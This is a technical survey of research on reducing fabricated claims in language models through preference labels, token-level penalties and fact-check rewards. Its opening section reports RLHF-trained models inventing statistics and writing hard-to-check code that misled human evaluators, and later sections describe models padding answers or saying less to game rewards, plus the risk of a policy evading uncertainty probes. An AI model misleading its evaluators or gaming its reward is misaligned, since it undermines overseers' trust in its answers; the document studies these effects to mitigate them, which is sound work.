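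In QuALITY, a reading test, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on screen. In APPS, a programming test, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

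Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using three rewards. For QuALITY, they trained one reward model on people's ratings of single answers and another on 38,716 whole-answer preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For APPS, where they had too few human ratings, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who typically tried only two or three simple cases.

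None of the three made the models much more accurate. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, ratings of single answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
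| QuALITY, whole-answer preference labels | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained models, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Carelessness does not explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). The programming result is the weakest statistically because it depends on only ten people.

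Fabricated details contributed to the result on QuALITY. Models invented evidence both before and after training, but what they invented before training was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics. An evaluator accepted the answer, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The evaluator could see the passage, but it is hard to check a quotation against 5,000 tokens in three minutes.

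The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer separate functions, and its incorrect programs often passed every test evaluators tried. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. Evaluators found the error in the original model's program but missed the one in the trained model's.

In these experiments the model's main answer was wrong, whereas in the insulin example only one detail was. The models were also small, and later ones may behave differently. But the results suggest that developers should not treat the detection rate as fixed. With the preference-label reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators did not approve fell from 53.3% to 29.8%. If training reduced the detection of small inventions in the same proportion, a rate of 28.56% would fall to about 16%. That is below the insulin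 example's break-even rate of 23%, so A would beat B 53% of the time. Labels that had weakly discouraged the invented reference in one round would encourage it in the next. OpenAI noted in its InstructGPT paper that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy.

The length of training may also matter. In slides for an RLHF course, Lambert describes a common pattern in which optimizing an imperfect reward first improves the result developers want and then makes it worse. A single measurement at the end of training would not show the turning point.

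### When whole-answer training reduced errors

Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward for true correctness, again one number for the whole answer. The models were correct more often, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the original rewards. The original runs therefore seem to have failed because of what the reward measured. On QuALITY, though, the new reward covered only the chosen answer, not the argument for it. Evaluators generally found the arguments unconvincing and often said they were unsure.

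Li and colleagues reported larger improvements in 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, giving an answer full reward if an automatic fact-checker found no false claims and no reward otherwise. The share of answers free of false claims rose from 34.6% to 90.2% on the financial questions in FinLLM-Eval, and from 40.4% to 89.8% on RAGTruth, a set of varied tasks based on supplied documents. Errors fell substantially even though every token in an answer still received the same advantage. Whole-answer feedback also reduced factual errors in Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 experiment discussed in the next section.

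The fact-checker that supplied the reward seems also to have measured the result, which probably exaggerates the gains. A third benchmark, ConFiQA, allows an independent check because its questions have known answers. On ConFiQA, the share of responses without false claims rose from 68.2% to 92.8%, but final-answer accuracy rose only from 70.6% to 73.8%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.8% to 36.2%. The independent check therefore shows a much smaller benefit, although a model can remove false supporting details without changing its final answer.

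The trained model also left out a lot. Li and colleagues scored how well responses preserved the information in the original model's answers, and Qwen3-8B scored 39.1% on FinLLM-Eval and 55.6% on RAGTruth. This is partly because the reward penalizes false claims but not missing true ones, so the model can avoid the penalty by saying less. Noise may also contribute. If seven of the eight answers in a group are clean and one contains a false number, every token in the eighth receives an advantage of −2.65, including its correct statements, while tokens in the clean answers receive only +0.38. When Li and colleagues penalized only the false tokens and rewarded the true ones in the same answer, the FinLLM-Eval score rose to 57.9%, but the model still lost much of the original information.

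## Labels that mark the false words themselves

A penalty on a whole answer applies to everything in it, including any invented reference. Since 2023, researchers have developed several methods that apply the penalty to the sentence, claim or token containing the error. In direct comparisons, these methods usually reduced false statements more than whole-answer training did, although whole-answer training often achieved much of the improvement.

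### Marking each type of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of label directly. They gave T5-large, a small language model, questions along with passages containing the relevant facts. Crowdworkers then highlighted three types of error in its answers:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, recorded for each part of a sentence
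- false or unverifiable facts, recorded for each sentence
- missing information, recorded for the whole answer

Workers often disagreed about where a false statement began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers therefore recorded factual errors by sentence.

Fine-Grained RLHF trains a separate reward model for each type of error. The factual reward model takes the passages and the answer as input, and gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The researchers weighted this reward by 0.5 and the other two by 0.3, then trained the policy with PPO. If answer A to the insulin question had ten accurate sentences followed by one with the invented reference, the weighted reward from a perfect factual reward model would be +0.5 for each of the ten and −0.5 for the last.

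The same workers also provided whole-answer preference labels. Marking the errors in one answer and comparing four answers in six pairs each took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. Workers agreed with each other more when marking errors than when comparing answers.

| Training | Sentences with no predicted factual error |
|---|---|
| Imitation of 1,000 human answers | 74.9% |
| Imitation, then whole-answer preferences | 78.1% |
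| Imitation, then marked errors | 81.6% |

Training on whole-answer preferences produced almost half as much improvement as training on marked errors. The measure favors training on marked errors, because the reward model that graded these sentences also supplied the reward for that training. But workers who checked answers to 200 test questions also found that training on marked errors worked better, and that whole-answer training greatly reduced factual errors.

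Conditions in this experiment were unusually good for whole-answer labels because the answers were short, the evidence was on hand, and workers had instructions to base their choice on all the errors they could find. Even so, the preference reward model correctly predicted only 57.2% of the workers' choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

Marking errors gives more information than a preference label and also puts the reward in a different place. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues changed only where the reward was given. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity scorer for two versions of the reward. One version scored the finished text, and the other scored the change in toxicity after each sentence. These changes add up to the score for the whole text, apart from a constant, so the total reward was effectively the same. Average toxicity, taking the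 worst of four samples per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores. The experiment shows that moving a reward closer to the error can help even when the label adds no information, though toxic language is easier to recognize than an invented reference.

### Correcting the error

A rater can also correct the false words, which produces two answers that differ in little else. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators do this for a model that describes images. The researchers collected about 1,400 pairs, with the corrected answer as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one. Answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The most common errors were wrong objects (41.2%), positions (20.3%) and numbers (16.5%).

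They divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is the quality that the developer wants, such as accuracy. Y_s is the superficial features that happen to accompany preferred answers, such as certain words, and Y_n is random variation in wording. When a model writes two answers separately, they can differ greatly in all three, and training may teach Y_s instead of Y_p. The two answers in a corrected pair have nearly the same style, length and wording, so they differ mainly in the correction. Correcting answer A would turn it into B or C, depending on whether the annotator deleted the reference or replaced it with the real one. Unlike in the comparison with D, a fuller account could not decide the label.

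As in the comparison between A and B, ordinary DPO already cancels the text before the first correction. Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected tokens extra weight when calculating an answer's log-probability:

(1/N) × [sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens]

Here γ is greater than 1, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If γ were 5, the 8 tokens of A's reference would account for 12% of the weight instead of 2.7%.

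Annotators checked 146 of the trained model's answers. They found a hallucinated object in 21.9% of them, compared with 33.6% for the original model, and a hallucination of any kind in 55.5%, compared with 74.7%. LLaVA-RLHF, a model trained on 10,000 preference labels, had rates of 37.7% and 72.6%.

The corrections account for only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also trained their model on human-labeled questions about images, which they found significantly reduced hallucination by itself, and they stopped randomly cropping the training images. LLaVA-RLHF also started from a different model, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the label type.

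A later test of corrected pairs gave poor results. Li and colleagues had a language model correct Qwen3-8B's false claims with as few changes as possible, then trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting pairs with ordinary DPO. On RAGTruth, the share of answers free of false claims rose from 40.4% to 52.4%, but only 11.6% of the new answers made at least as many claims as the original model's. This shows that closely matched pairs don't guarantee a good result, but it doesn't contradict RLHF-V, because these corrections came from a model and had no extra weight in training.

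To correct an error, an annotator also has to know the right answer. An annotator describing an image can look at it, but one correcting answer A has to find the 1922 report. Deleting the invented reference is easier, and it avoids teaching the policy to cite papers it doesn't know.

### Skipping the sentences that teach the wrong lesson

A developer can keep ordinary preference pairs and leave the misleading sentences out of the update. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B and had an automatic checker mark every sentence as true or false. They labeled the answer with the highest share of true sentences as preferred and the one with the lowest share as rejected. Their DPO loss excludes the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true sentences in the rejected answer.

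If answer A were preferred in such a pair, training would make its accurate account more likely without directly reinforcing the reference. If A were rejected, training would make only the sentence with the reference less likely.

On 177 test questions, the share of true sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5% with the mask and to 68.4% with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The checker that scored these sentences had also chosen the training pairs, but FActScore, which works differently, also showed a rise, from 19.4% to 25.6% with the mask and to 23.4% with ordinary DPO. By either measure, ordinary DPO achieved about two-thirds of the masked model's gain. On biographies, which were not in the training data, the masked model's false claims per answer fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but its true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

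Masking does not solve the problem of unfamiliar facts. When Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document while it wrote the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones, the share of true sentences fell to 39.4% after training. The mask had removed the sentences marked false from the preferred answers, so learning from those sentences cannot explain the decline. The trained model also wrote far more, and the number of false sentences across the test set rose from 476 to 1,347. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation of the same problem in their biographies.

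### Penalizing single tokens

BALTO, the method by Li and colleagues, narrows the penalty to individual tokens. It is designed for questions that come with reference documents, and labels each answer in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the checkable claims from the answer, such as statements about names, numbers, dates and relations.
2. It compares each claim with the documents and decides whether they support it.
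3. In each unsupported claim, it identifies the shortest piece of text responsible for the error. If a report gives a different figure for a fall in revenue, "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" has only one wrong piece, "11.4%". If the model cannot isolate the error, the whole claim counts as false.
4. A program matches these pieces of text to the answer's tokens.

Let N− be the number of false tokens and N+ the number of tokens in supported claims. BALTO then sets each token's advantage directly:

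| Token | Advantage |
|---|---|
| False | −1 |
| In a supported claim | N−/N+ |
| Any other | 0 |

Suppose answer A's 300 tokens include the 8 false ones and 120 in supported claims. Each false token receives −1, each supported token receives 8/120, or about +0.067, and the other 172 receive 0. The penalties total −8 and the rewards +8, so the update moves probability from the invented reference toward the supported claims without pushing the answer as a whole up or down.

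In the earlier GRPO example, A's high score rewarded its invented reference along with the rest of the answer. BALTO avoids this because it doesn't compare A with other answers. BALTO also provides a training signal when every answer in a group contains an invention, which an all-or-nothing reward would not.

If an answer has no false tokens, BALTO sets every advantage to zero. Answer B would therefore get no credit for its accuracy or for any safe statements added to it.

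Li and colleagues compared BALTO with several other methods on Qwen3-8B. Two used GRPO with whole-answer rewards; one reward was all-or-nothing, and the other was the share of claims that were true. A third, FSPO, starts from a whole-answer advantage and reverses its sign for claims that don't match it, so a false claim in a high-scoring answer gets a penalty as large as the answer's reward. In the table, "clean" is the share of answers with no false claims, and "as many claims" is the share with at least as many claims as the original model's answer.

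| Method | RAGTruth: clean | RAGTruth: as many claims | FinLLM-Eval: clean | FinLLM-Eval: as many claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | – | 34.6% | – |
| All-or-nothing reward | 89.8% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| Share of true claims | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| FSPO | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |

BALTO produced the most clean answers on both benchmarks. It beat the better whole-answer reward by 6.4 points on RAGTruth but by only 0.8 on FinLLM-Eval, where its main benefit was that answers kept more of their claims. FSPO also works below the level of the whole answer, yet it left many more errors than either whole-answer reward. Finding the false words is evidently not enough if the size of the penalty still depends on the whole answer's score.

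BALTO also did better on measures that don't depend on the fact-checker used in training. Its final answers on ConFiQA were 80.2% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the model trained with the share-of-claims reward and 70.6% before training. On each of the other two benchmarks, a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the share-of-claims model's answers over BALTO's only 37.2% of the time.

The advantage was less consistent for the smaller Qwen3-4B. BALTO's accuracy on ConFiQA was 38.6%, versus 37.8% for the share-of-claims reward, but on FinLLM-Eval, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the share-of-claims model's answers 57.7% of the time.

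Marking the exact false words takes little extra time once a developer already checks every claim. It added about 3% to the checking time and, by the researchers' estimate, about 1% to the time for a training step.

### What the variance theorem assumes

Answer A barely meets the variance condition, 256 against 300, which is derived by treating an update as a weighted sum of token gradients. The absolute values of BALTO's weights for answer A add up to 16, half from the false tokens and half from the supported ones. The variance of its update is therefore at most 16², or 256, times that of a single token, however the gradients are correlated. The square of GRPO's weight averages 1 over many answers, so the variance of its update is at least 300 times that of a single token if the correlations average zero or more.

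The proof assumes that all token gradients share one covariance matrix, scaled only by how strongly each pair is correlated. It also holds the answer's length, reward and labels fixed, so it leaves out the noise from sampling different answers.

More important in practice, the proof covers the sum only before the algorithm clips it or divides it by length. GRPO divides by all 300 tokens, but BALTO divides by only the 128 factual ones. After this division, the upper limit on BALTO's noise is 256/128², or 0.0156, which is above GRPO's lower limit of 300/300², or 0.0033, so the theorem no longer guarantees that BALTO is less noisy.

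BALTO may still be less noisy, because 256 is a worst case. If the token gradients were uncorrelated, the variance after division would be about 0.0005 for BALTO, less than a sixth of GRPO's. In training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients averaged 0.020 in size, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the other methods. This does not show that they were less noisy, since they could be smaller because BALTO gives most tokens little or no weight. Li and colleagues describe the theorem as motivation for the method, not as a tight guarantee about the optimizer they used.

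### Sentences, claims or tokens

*FoRAG* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how finely a developer checks an answer from how finely the developer assigns the reward. A developer could check every claim and still combine the results into one score.

In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared rewards given once per answer, once per sentence and once per statement. In their method, RLFH, the model being trained splits its own answer into single statements, compares each one with Wikipedia text, and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5. For Llama-3.1-8B, average FActScore across three test sets rose from 0.639 to 0.647 with rewards per answer, 0.669 per sentence and 0.686 per statement. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.638 to 0.651, 0.655 and 0.668. Smaller units gave higher scores for both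 models, but with rewards per statement, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 59.3% of the requests for biographies, down from 73.1%.

BALTO also worked better when it penalized only the wrong tokens. When Li and colleagues penalized whole false claims instead, the share of clean answers on FinLLM-Eval fell from 92.5% to 82.4%, and the share with as many claims as the original fell from 57.9% to 46.8%. A whole-claim penalty discourages correct words such as "total revenue declined" along with the wrong percentage.

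Assigning credit to smaller units of text does not always work better, though. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long and colleagues trained an image-description model with a separate reward for each part of a sentence. When they assigned credit to individual objects instead, training became unstable, and the model mentioned more real objects but also more imaginary ones. They think such narrow credit breaks up phrases whose words depend on each other.

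### Saying less and padding

Long and colleagues found that a penalty on whole descriptions taught their model to say less. Hallucinated objects fell to 4% of the objects mentioned, but the model also left out many objects that were in the picture.

Penalties on single tokens can also lead a model to make fewer claims. When Li and colleagues removed BALTO's reward for supported tokens, the share of FinLLM-Eval answers with as many claims as the original fell from 57.9% to 36.1%. The share of clean answers also fell, from 92.5% to 78.2%, so the reward for supported tokens helped accuracy too.

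A fixed reward for each true claim creates the opposite incentive. In answer A, +1 for every supported token would total +120, compared with −8 for the invented reference, and each further safe statement would add to the total. If a true sentence gets +1 and a false one −1, adding a sentence that is true with probability p changes the reward by 2p − 1 on average. This is positive whenever p is above one half, so including a citation with a 60% chance of being correct raises the policy's expected reward. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed +1 for supported tokens, answers kept more of their claims (77.4%), but only 49.6% were clean.

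Padding was a problem in several other projects. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes small reasoning models that received +1 or −1 for each step and learned to write correct steps that added no information. The remedy was a further penalty based on how closely a step resembled an earlier one. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that padding can also get around a penalty on the share of false claims. A model with one false claim in 20 can halve its error rate by adding 20 true but trivial ones. In Fine-Grained RLHF, removing the reward for relevance made answers about three-quarters longer, because the model copied large parts of the passages.

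Long and colleagues designed their reward to discourage both habits. Each part of a sentence earns a reward for every real object it mentions for the first time and a smaller one for repeats. It gets a small penalty if it mentions no object, and a negative reward if it mentions any imaginary object, however many real ones accompany it. Training mainly taught the model to say more without making more errors. The share of real objects that the description covered rose from 50.5% to 69.6%, while the share of mentioned objects that were imaginary fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. On a second benchmark, AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2% and hallucinations hardly changed, going from 4.9% to 4.8%.

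BALTO's balanced reward removes the incentive to pad but, as its results on FinLLM-Eval show, only partly prevents saying less.

### When the checker is wrong or has no evidence

When a checker labels individual tokens, its mistakes can penalize supported words or leave false ones unpenalized. Li and colleagues tested the effect of both mistakes by corrupting BALTO's labels on FinLLM-Eval. The share of clean answers fell from 92.5% to 87.5% when they dropped the labels of 20% of the false tokens, and to 76.5% when they marked 20% of the supported tokens as false.

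False alarms may have done more damage because an answer like A has far more supported tokens than false ones. Missing 20% of answer A's eight false tokens would spare one or two of them. Marking 20% of its supported tokens as false would wrongly penalize 24, three times the number of tokens that are actually false.

BALTO's actual checker produced far fewer false alarms than that. In the human review of 90 answers, it extracted 88.8% of the claims, flagged 92.4% of the false ones, and marked 89.8% of the wrong tokens in the claims it had correctly flagged. If these steps fail independently, about 74% of false tokens receive a penalty.

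That last figure could grow as training succeeds. If false claims became a tenth as common and the checker kept raising false alarms at the same rate, only about 30% of the statements it flagged would be false. The rest of the penalties would fall on true statements, adding to the policy's incentive to say less.

Missing evidence causes errors even if the checker compares the answer with the documents perfectly. BALTO would penalize answer C's real reference if the documents didn't mention the 1922 report. The documents can also be wrong. ConFiQA deliberately includes text that contradicts real facts and counts an answer as correct if it follows that text. BALTO therefore trains a model to agree with its sources, which makes it more truthful only when the sources are right. Li and colleagues suggest extending the method to questions without documents by searching for evidence, but they did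 not test this.

Long and colleagues avoided some of these gaps by recording whether each of 160 kinds of object was present or absent in 5,000 images. Training with these labels raised coverage of the 160 kinds to 69.6%. Training with an older set of labels that covered fewer objects raised it only to 52.0%, because many true statements earned no reward. A complete list like this is feasible for common objects in a photograph, but not for a subject like the history of medicine.

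RLFH has a further risk because the policy checks its own statements. Wen, Lou and colleagues warn that a model could make an error and then approve it. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B did better as its own judge than with any other judge they tried, but it had Wikipedia text to compare its statements with. A model that checked an invented reference from memory might repeat the mistake.

### Rewards from a model's own doubt

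When no document is available, the policy's internal activity may still indicate that it is guessing. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used this activity to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in Gemma's answers with a web search. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take Gemma's internal activations as input, to predict Gemini's verdicts.

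One probe locates claims and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two further probes score its retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as the reward. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but this figure depends on running the probes while the model writes and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair. The trained policy alone made 10% fewer false claims. It averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims overall.

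The method's main advantage is its price. Rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, and the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. But the probes are less thorough. They caught 56% of the hallucinations in the trained policy's answers, and about 15% of what they flagged was not a hallucination.

A policy might also learn to produce activations in which the probes miss signs of uncertainty. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by calculating the training rewards from the activations of an unchanged copy of the original model. The policy could then evade the probes only through the text it wrote, and the researchers found that it learned to fix errors instead. They caution that this might change with longer training.

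*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a model's attention patterns as a training reward for answers based on retrieved documents. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a detector trained to mark false tokens could supply training rewards.

A model's confidence alone would be a poor substitute for these signals. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked a model during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and found that it became more certain at key tokens whether or not its answer was right. By the end, it was more certain in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so a reward for confidence would have reinforced those errors.

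Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the trained policy's improvement would show up in whole-answer judgments. They gave Gemini 1,000 pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the trained policy without any repairs, and asked which was better on completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy. Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Whole-answer labels from this judge would have barely rewarded the policy for making 10% fewer false claims.

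## Whole-answer scores based on a fact check

Unlike Gemini's overall choices, a whole-answer score can respond strongly to one invented reference if the score comes from a fact check and other qualities cannot outweigh the result. However, a model can also pass a fact check by writing less, or by writing things that are true but useless.

### Ranking answers by their share of true claims

The smallest change is to keep whole-answer preference labels but base them on a fact check. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They used FActScore to check each biography's claims against Wikipedia. For each pair of biographies of the same person, they labeled the one with the higher share of supported claims as preferred. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so this produced about 13,000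 labels without a human rater.

After DPO on these labels, Llama-2 7B made 2.00 false claims per biography, down from 5.19, and its correct claims rose from 12.19 to 17.06. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, made 6.41 false claims and 19.03 correct ones. The improvement probably isn't an artifact of the automatic checker. People recruited through Prolific judged 84.6% of the claims correct in biographies from a version based on the older Llama-1, up from 58.2% before this training.

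Tian and colleagues also tested a method that didn't use Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer to estimate whether the claim was true. The number of false claims fell almost as far, to 2.06, but the number of correct claims also fell slightly, to 11.31.

In the insulin example, these labels would favor B and C over A, as a developer would want. They would also favor D over A, although D contains about half as much as A. The label is the same whether the losing answer has one false claim or twenty.

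### How Binary RAR scores an answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, published in October 2025 by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, uses a stricter score. Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward) works in three steps:

1. Before training, the researchers search Google for pages related to each prompt, using an existing answer as the query. They store up to ten pages and drop prompts with fewer than three.
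2. When the policy writes an answer, a keyword-based search picks the eight stored passages that best match the prompt and the answer.
3. A second model, Qwen3-32B, reads the answer and the passages and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to every token. If A, B, C and D formed one group and the checker caught A's invented reference, A would get an advantage of −1.73 despite its clear account, and the other three would get +0.58 each.

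The checker might well miss it, though. Its instructions give full marks to claims that the passages neither support nor contradict, and a web page about insulin won't include a statement that the invented journal doesn't exist. The instructions do list wrong attributions as errors, so a page naming the real 1922 report might be enough for the checker to catch the error. Otherwise A gets the same reward as B and C. An invented date is easier to catch because the true date contradicts it. Binary RAR's results are therefore better evidence about false dates, names and numbers than about invented references.

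A checker that required support for every claim would catch A's fabricated reference, but it would also penalize C's real one whenever the stored pages didn't include it.

### Three rewards for the same model

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on Binary RAR and on two other rewards. One was an LLM judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The other was VeriScore, which automatically splits an answer into checkable claims, looks each one up, and gives a graded score. They also ran DPO on pairs that VeriScore ranked.

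| Training | False claims in long answers | Short questions answered wrongly | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on fact-ranked pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| LLM judge's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Graded claim score | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The first column shows the share of claims that were false, averaged over biographies and questions about other people, places and things. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it checked the claims and counted unsupported ones as false, which made the test stricter than the reward. The test also used different models from the reward, so the result is less circular than most.

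The LLM judge's rating made long answers less accurate, including those from the smaller Qwen3-4B (66.2% to 68.1%). One example suggests why. When the researchers corrected the factual error in an answer, the judge's rating rose by only 0.1 points. If ratings of answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of one point for other reasons, it would take about 1,600 answers for a 0.1-point difference to reach two standard errors. An invented detail could easily raise the rating more by making an answer look a little more thorough than it lowered the rating by being false.

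The graded score reduced false claims almost as much as Binary RAR did, but the answers got worse. The model learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question, or to stay so general that it could hardly be wrong. The researchers stopped this run after 1,000 steps to limit the damage, while the others typically ran for 2,000. With Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval win rate fell much less, from 41.7% to 38.4%.

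Neither half of Binary RAR's design seems to be enough by itself. VeriScore was still sensitive to style after being converted to a pass-or-fail score with a 50% threshold. Asking Qwen3-32B to rate factuality from 0 to 10 let the policy exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. Keeping a percentage score but counting only contradicted claims as false again encouraged true statements of little relevance.

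Binary RAR's most encouraging result is on biographies. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims fell from about 21 to 5. These averages don't show whether the shorter biographies kept the same true facts. AlpacaEval answers also became shorter, and their win rate, unadjusted for length, stayed at about 59%.

On short questions, the improvement came mostly from abstention, because "I don't know" also receives a reward of 1. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions about both famous and obscure entities. When the researchers made it guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, up from 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

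### When one more claim is worth adding

Suppose an answer contains 30 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. The probability that all 30 are true is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If each claim has a 90% chance instead, the probability drops to about 4%. Real errors cluster, so the chance of an error-free answer is usually higher, but an all-or-nothing score still penalizes long answers unless the model is very reliable.

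Adding one more claim that is true with probability p multiplies the expected all-or-nothing reward by p, so the expected reward falls unless the claim is certain to be true.

By contrast, adding a claim raises the expected share of true claims if the new claim is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim. If S of T claims are true and the new claim has probability p of being true, the expected share becomes (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher than S/T whenever p is higher than S/T. When such a share is the score, a weak model that gets only half its claims right therefore gains from adding claims that are only slightly more likely to be true than false.

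With ordinary preference labels, adding a reference that may be false wins more comparisons than it loses as long as (1 − p) × the detection rate stays below 23%, the break-even detection rate from the insulin example.

| Score | The extra claim helps if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | it never helps |
| Share of true claims, 27 of 30 true so far | 90% |
| Share of true claims, 15 of 30 true so far | 50% |
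| Preference label, raters notice every false detail | 77% |
| Preference label, raters notice 28.56% | 20% |
| Preference label, raters notice 12% | 0% (it always helps) |

Preference labels from inattentive raters therefore encourage a model to guess, while an all-or-nothing score encourages it to stay silent. Scoring by the share of true claims encourages it to add safe filler, as happened in the graded run.

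An all-or-nothing score can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If only 4% of answers are clean, about 29% of groups of eight contain at least one clean answer. In the rest, every answer scores 0, so every advantage is zero. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses Binary RAR as a baseline and describes its training signal as sparse but robust.

### Keeping answers from shrinking

The all-or-nothing score never rewards an extra claim, so Binary RAR relies on the penalty for moving away from the original model to keep answers informative. The best policy weights each answer by e^(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO, so with β = 0.001 a clean answer's weight is e^1000 times that of a flawed one. In theory, the policy would write only clean answers, in the same proportions as the original model did.

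Even this ideal policy would write shorter answers. Suppose the original model writes 10 claims half the time and 30 claims the other half, and each claim has a 90% chance of being correct. About 35% of the short answers and 4% of the long ones are clean, so 89% of all clean answers are short. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct, only 60% of clean answers are short, so a more reliable model loses much less detail under this reward.

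In practice, training stops well before this optimum, so the strength of the penalty matters. In one test with β = 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers that raised its reward but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, which suggests that developers have to find a safe value for each model.

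Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had less success with an all-or-nothing reward. Their reward was 1 only if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence, so an answer also failed if a claim merely lacked evidence. They measured coverage with a checklist for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list of points that a good answer should include, and a third model merged the two lists. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results, averaged over four benchmarks.

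| Reward | Answers with every claim supported | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Weighted mix | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The mix gave 50% of the weight to whether every sentence was supported, 40% to the checklist and 10% to whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the original model. An answer with one unsupported sentence lost half a point but kept its credit for coverage.

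The share of fully supported answers makes the strict reward look better than it was. If claims were independent, a 21.4% chance that all 16 claims in an answer were supported would mean that each claim had about a 91% chance of being supported. At that rate, cutting the answer to 11.7 claims would by itself raise the share of fully supported answers to 32%, more than half of the improvement. The same calculation gives about 93% per claim for the strict reward and 95% for the mix. These estimates are rough because errors cluster and the benchmarks differ, but Wang and colleagues also found that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the other two measures.

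Answers from the second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, shrank even more under the strict reward. Coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163, and claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6. The strict reward also hurt performance on tasks that have little to do with facts, such as creative writing, where Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

### Precision, detail and relevance

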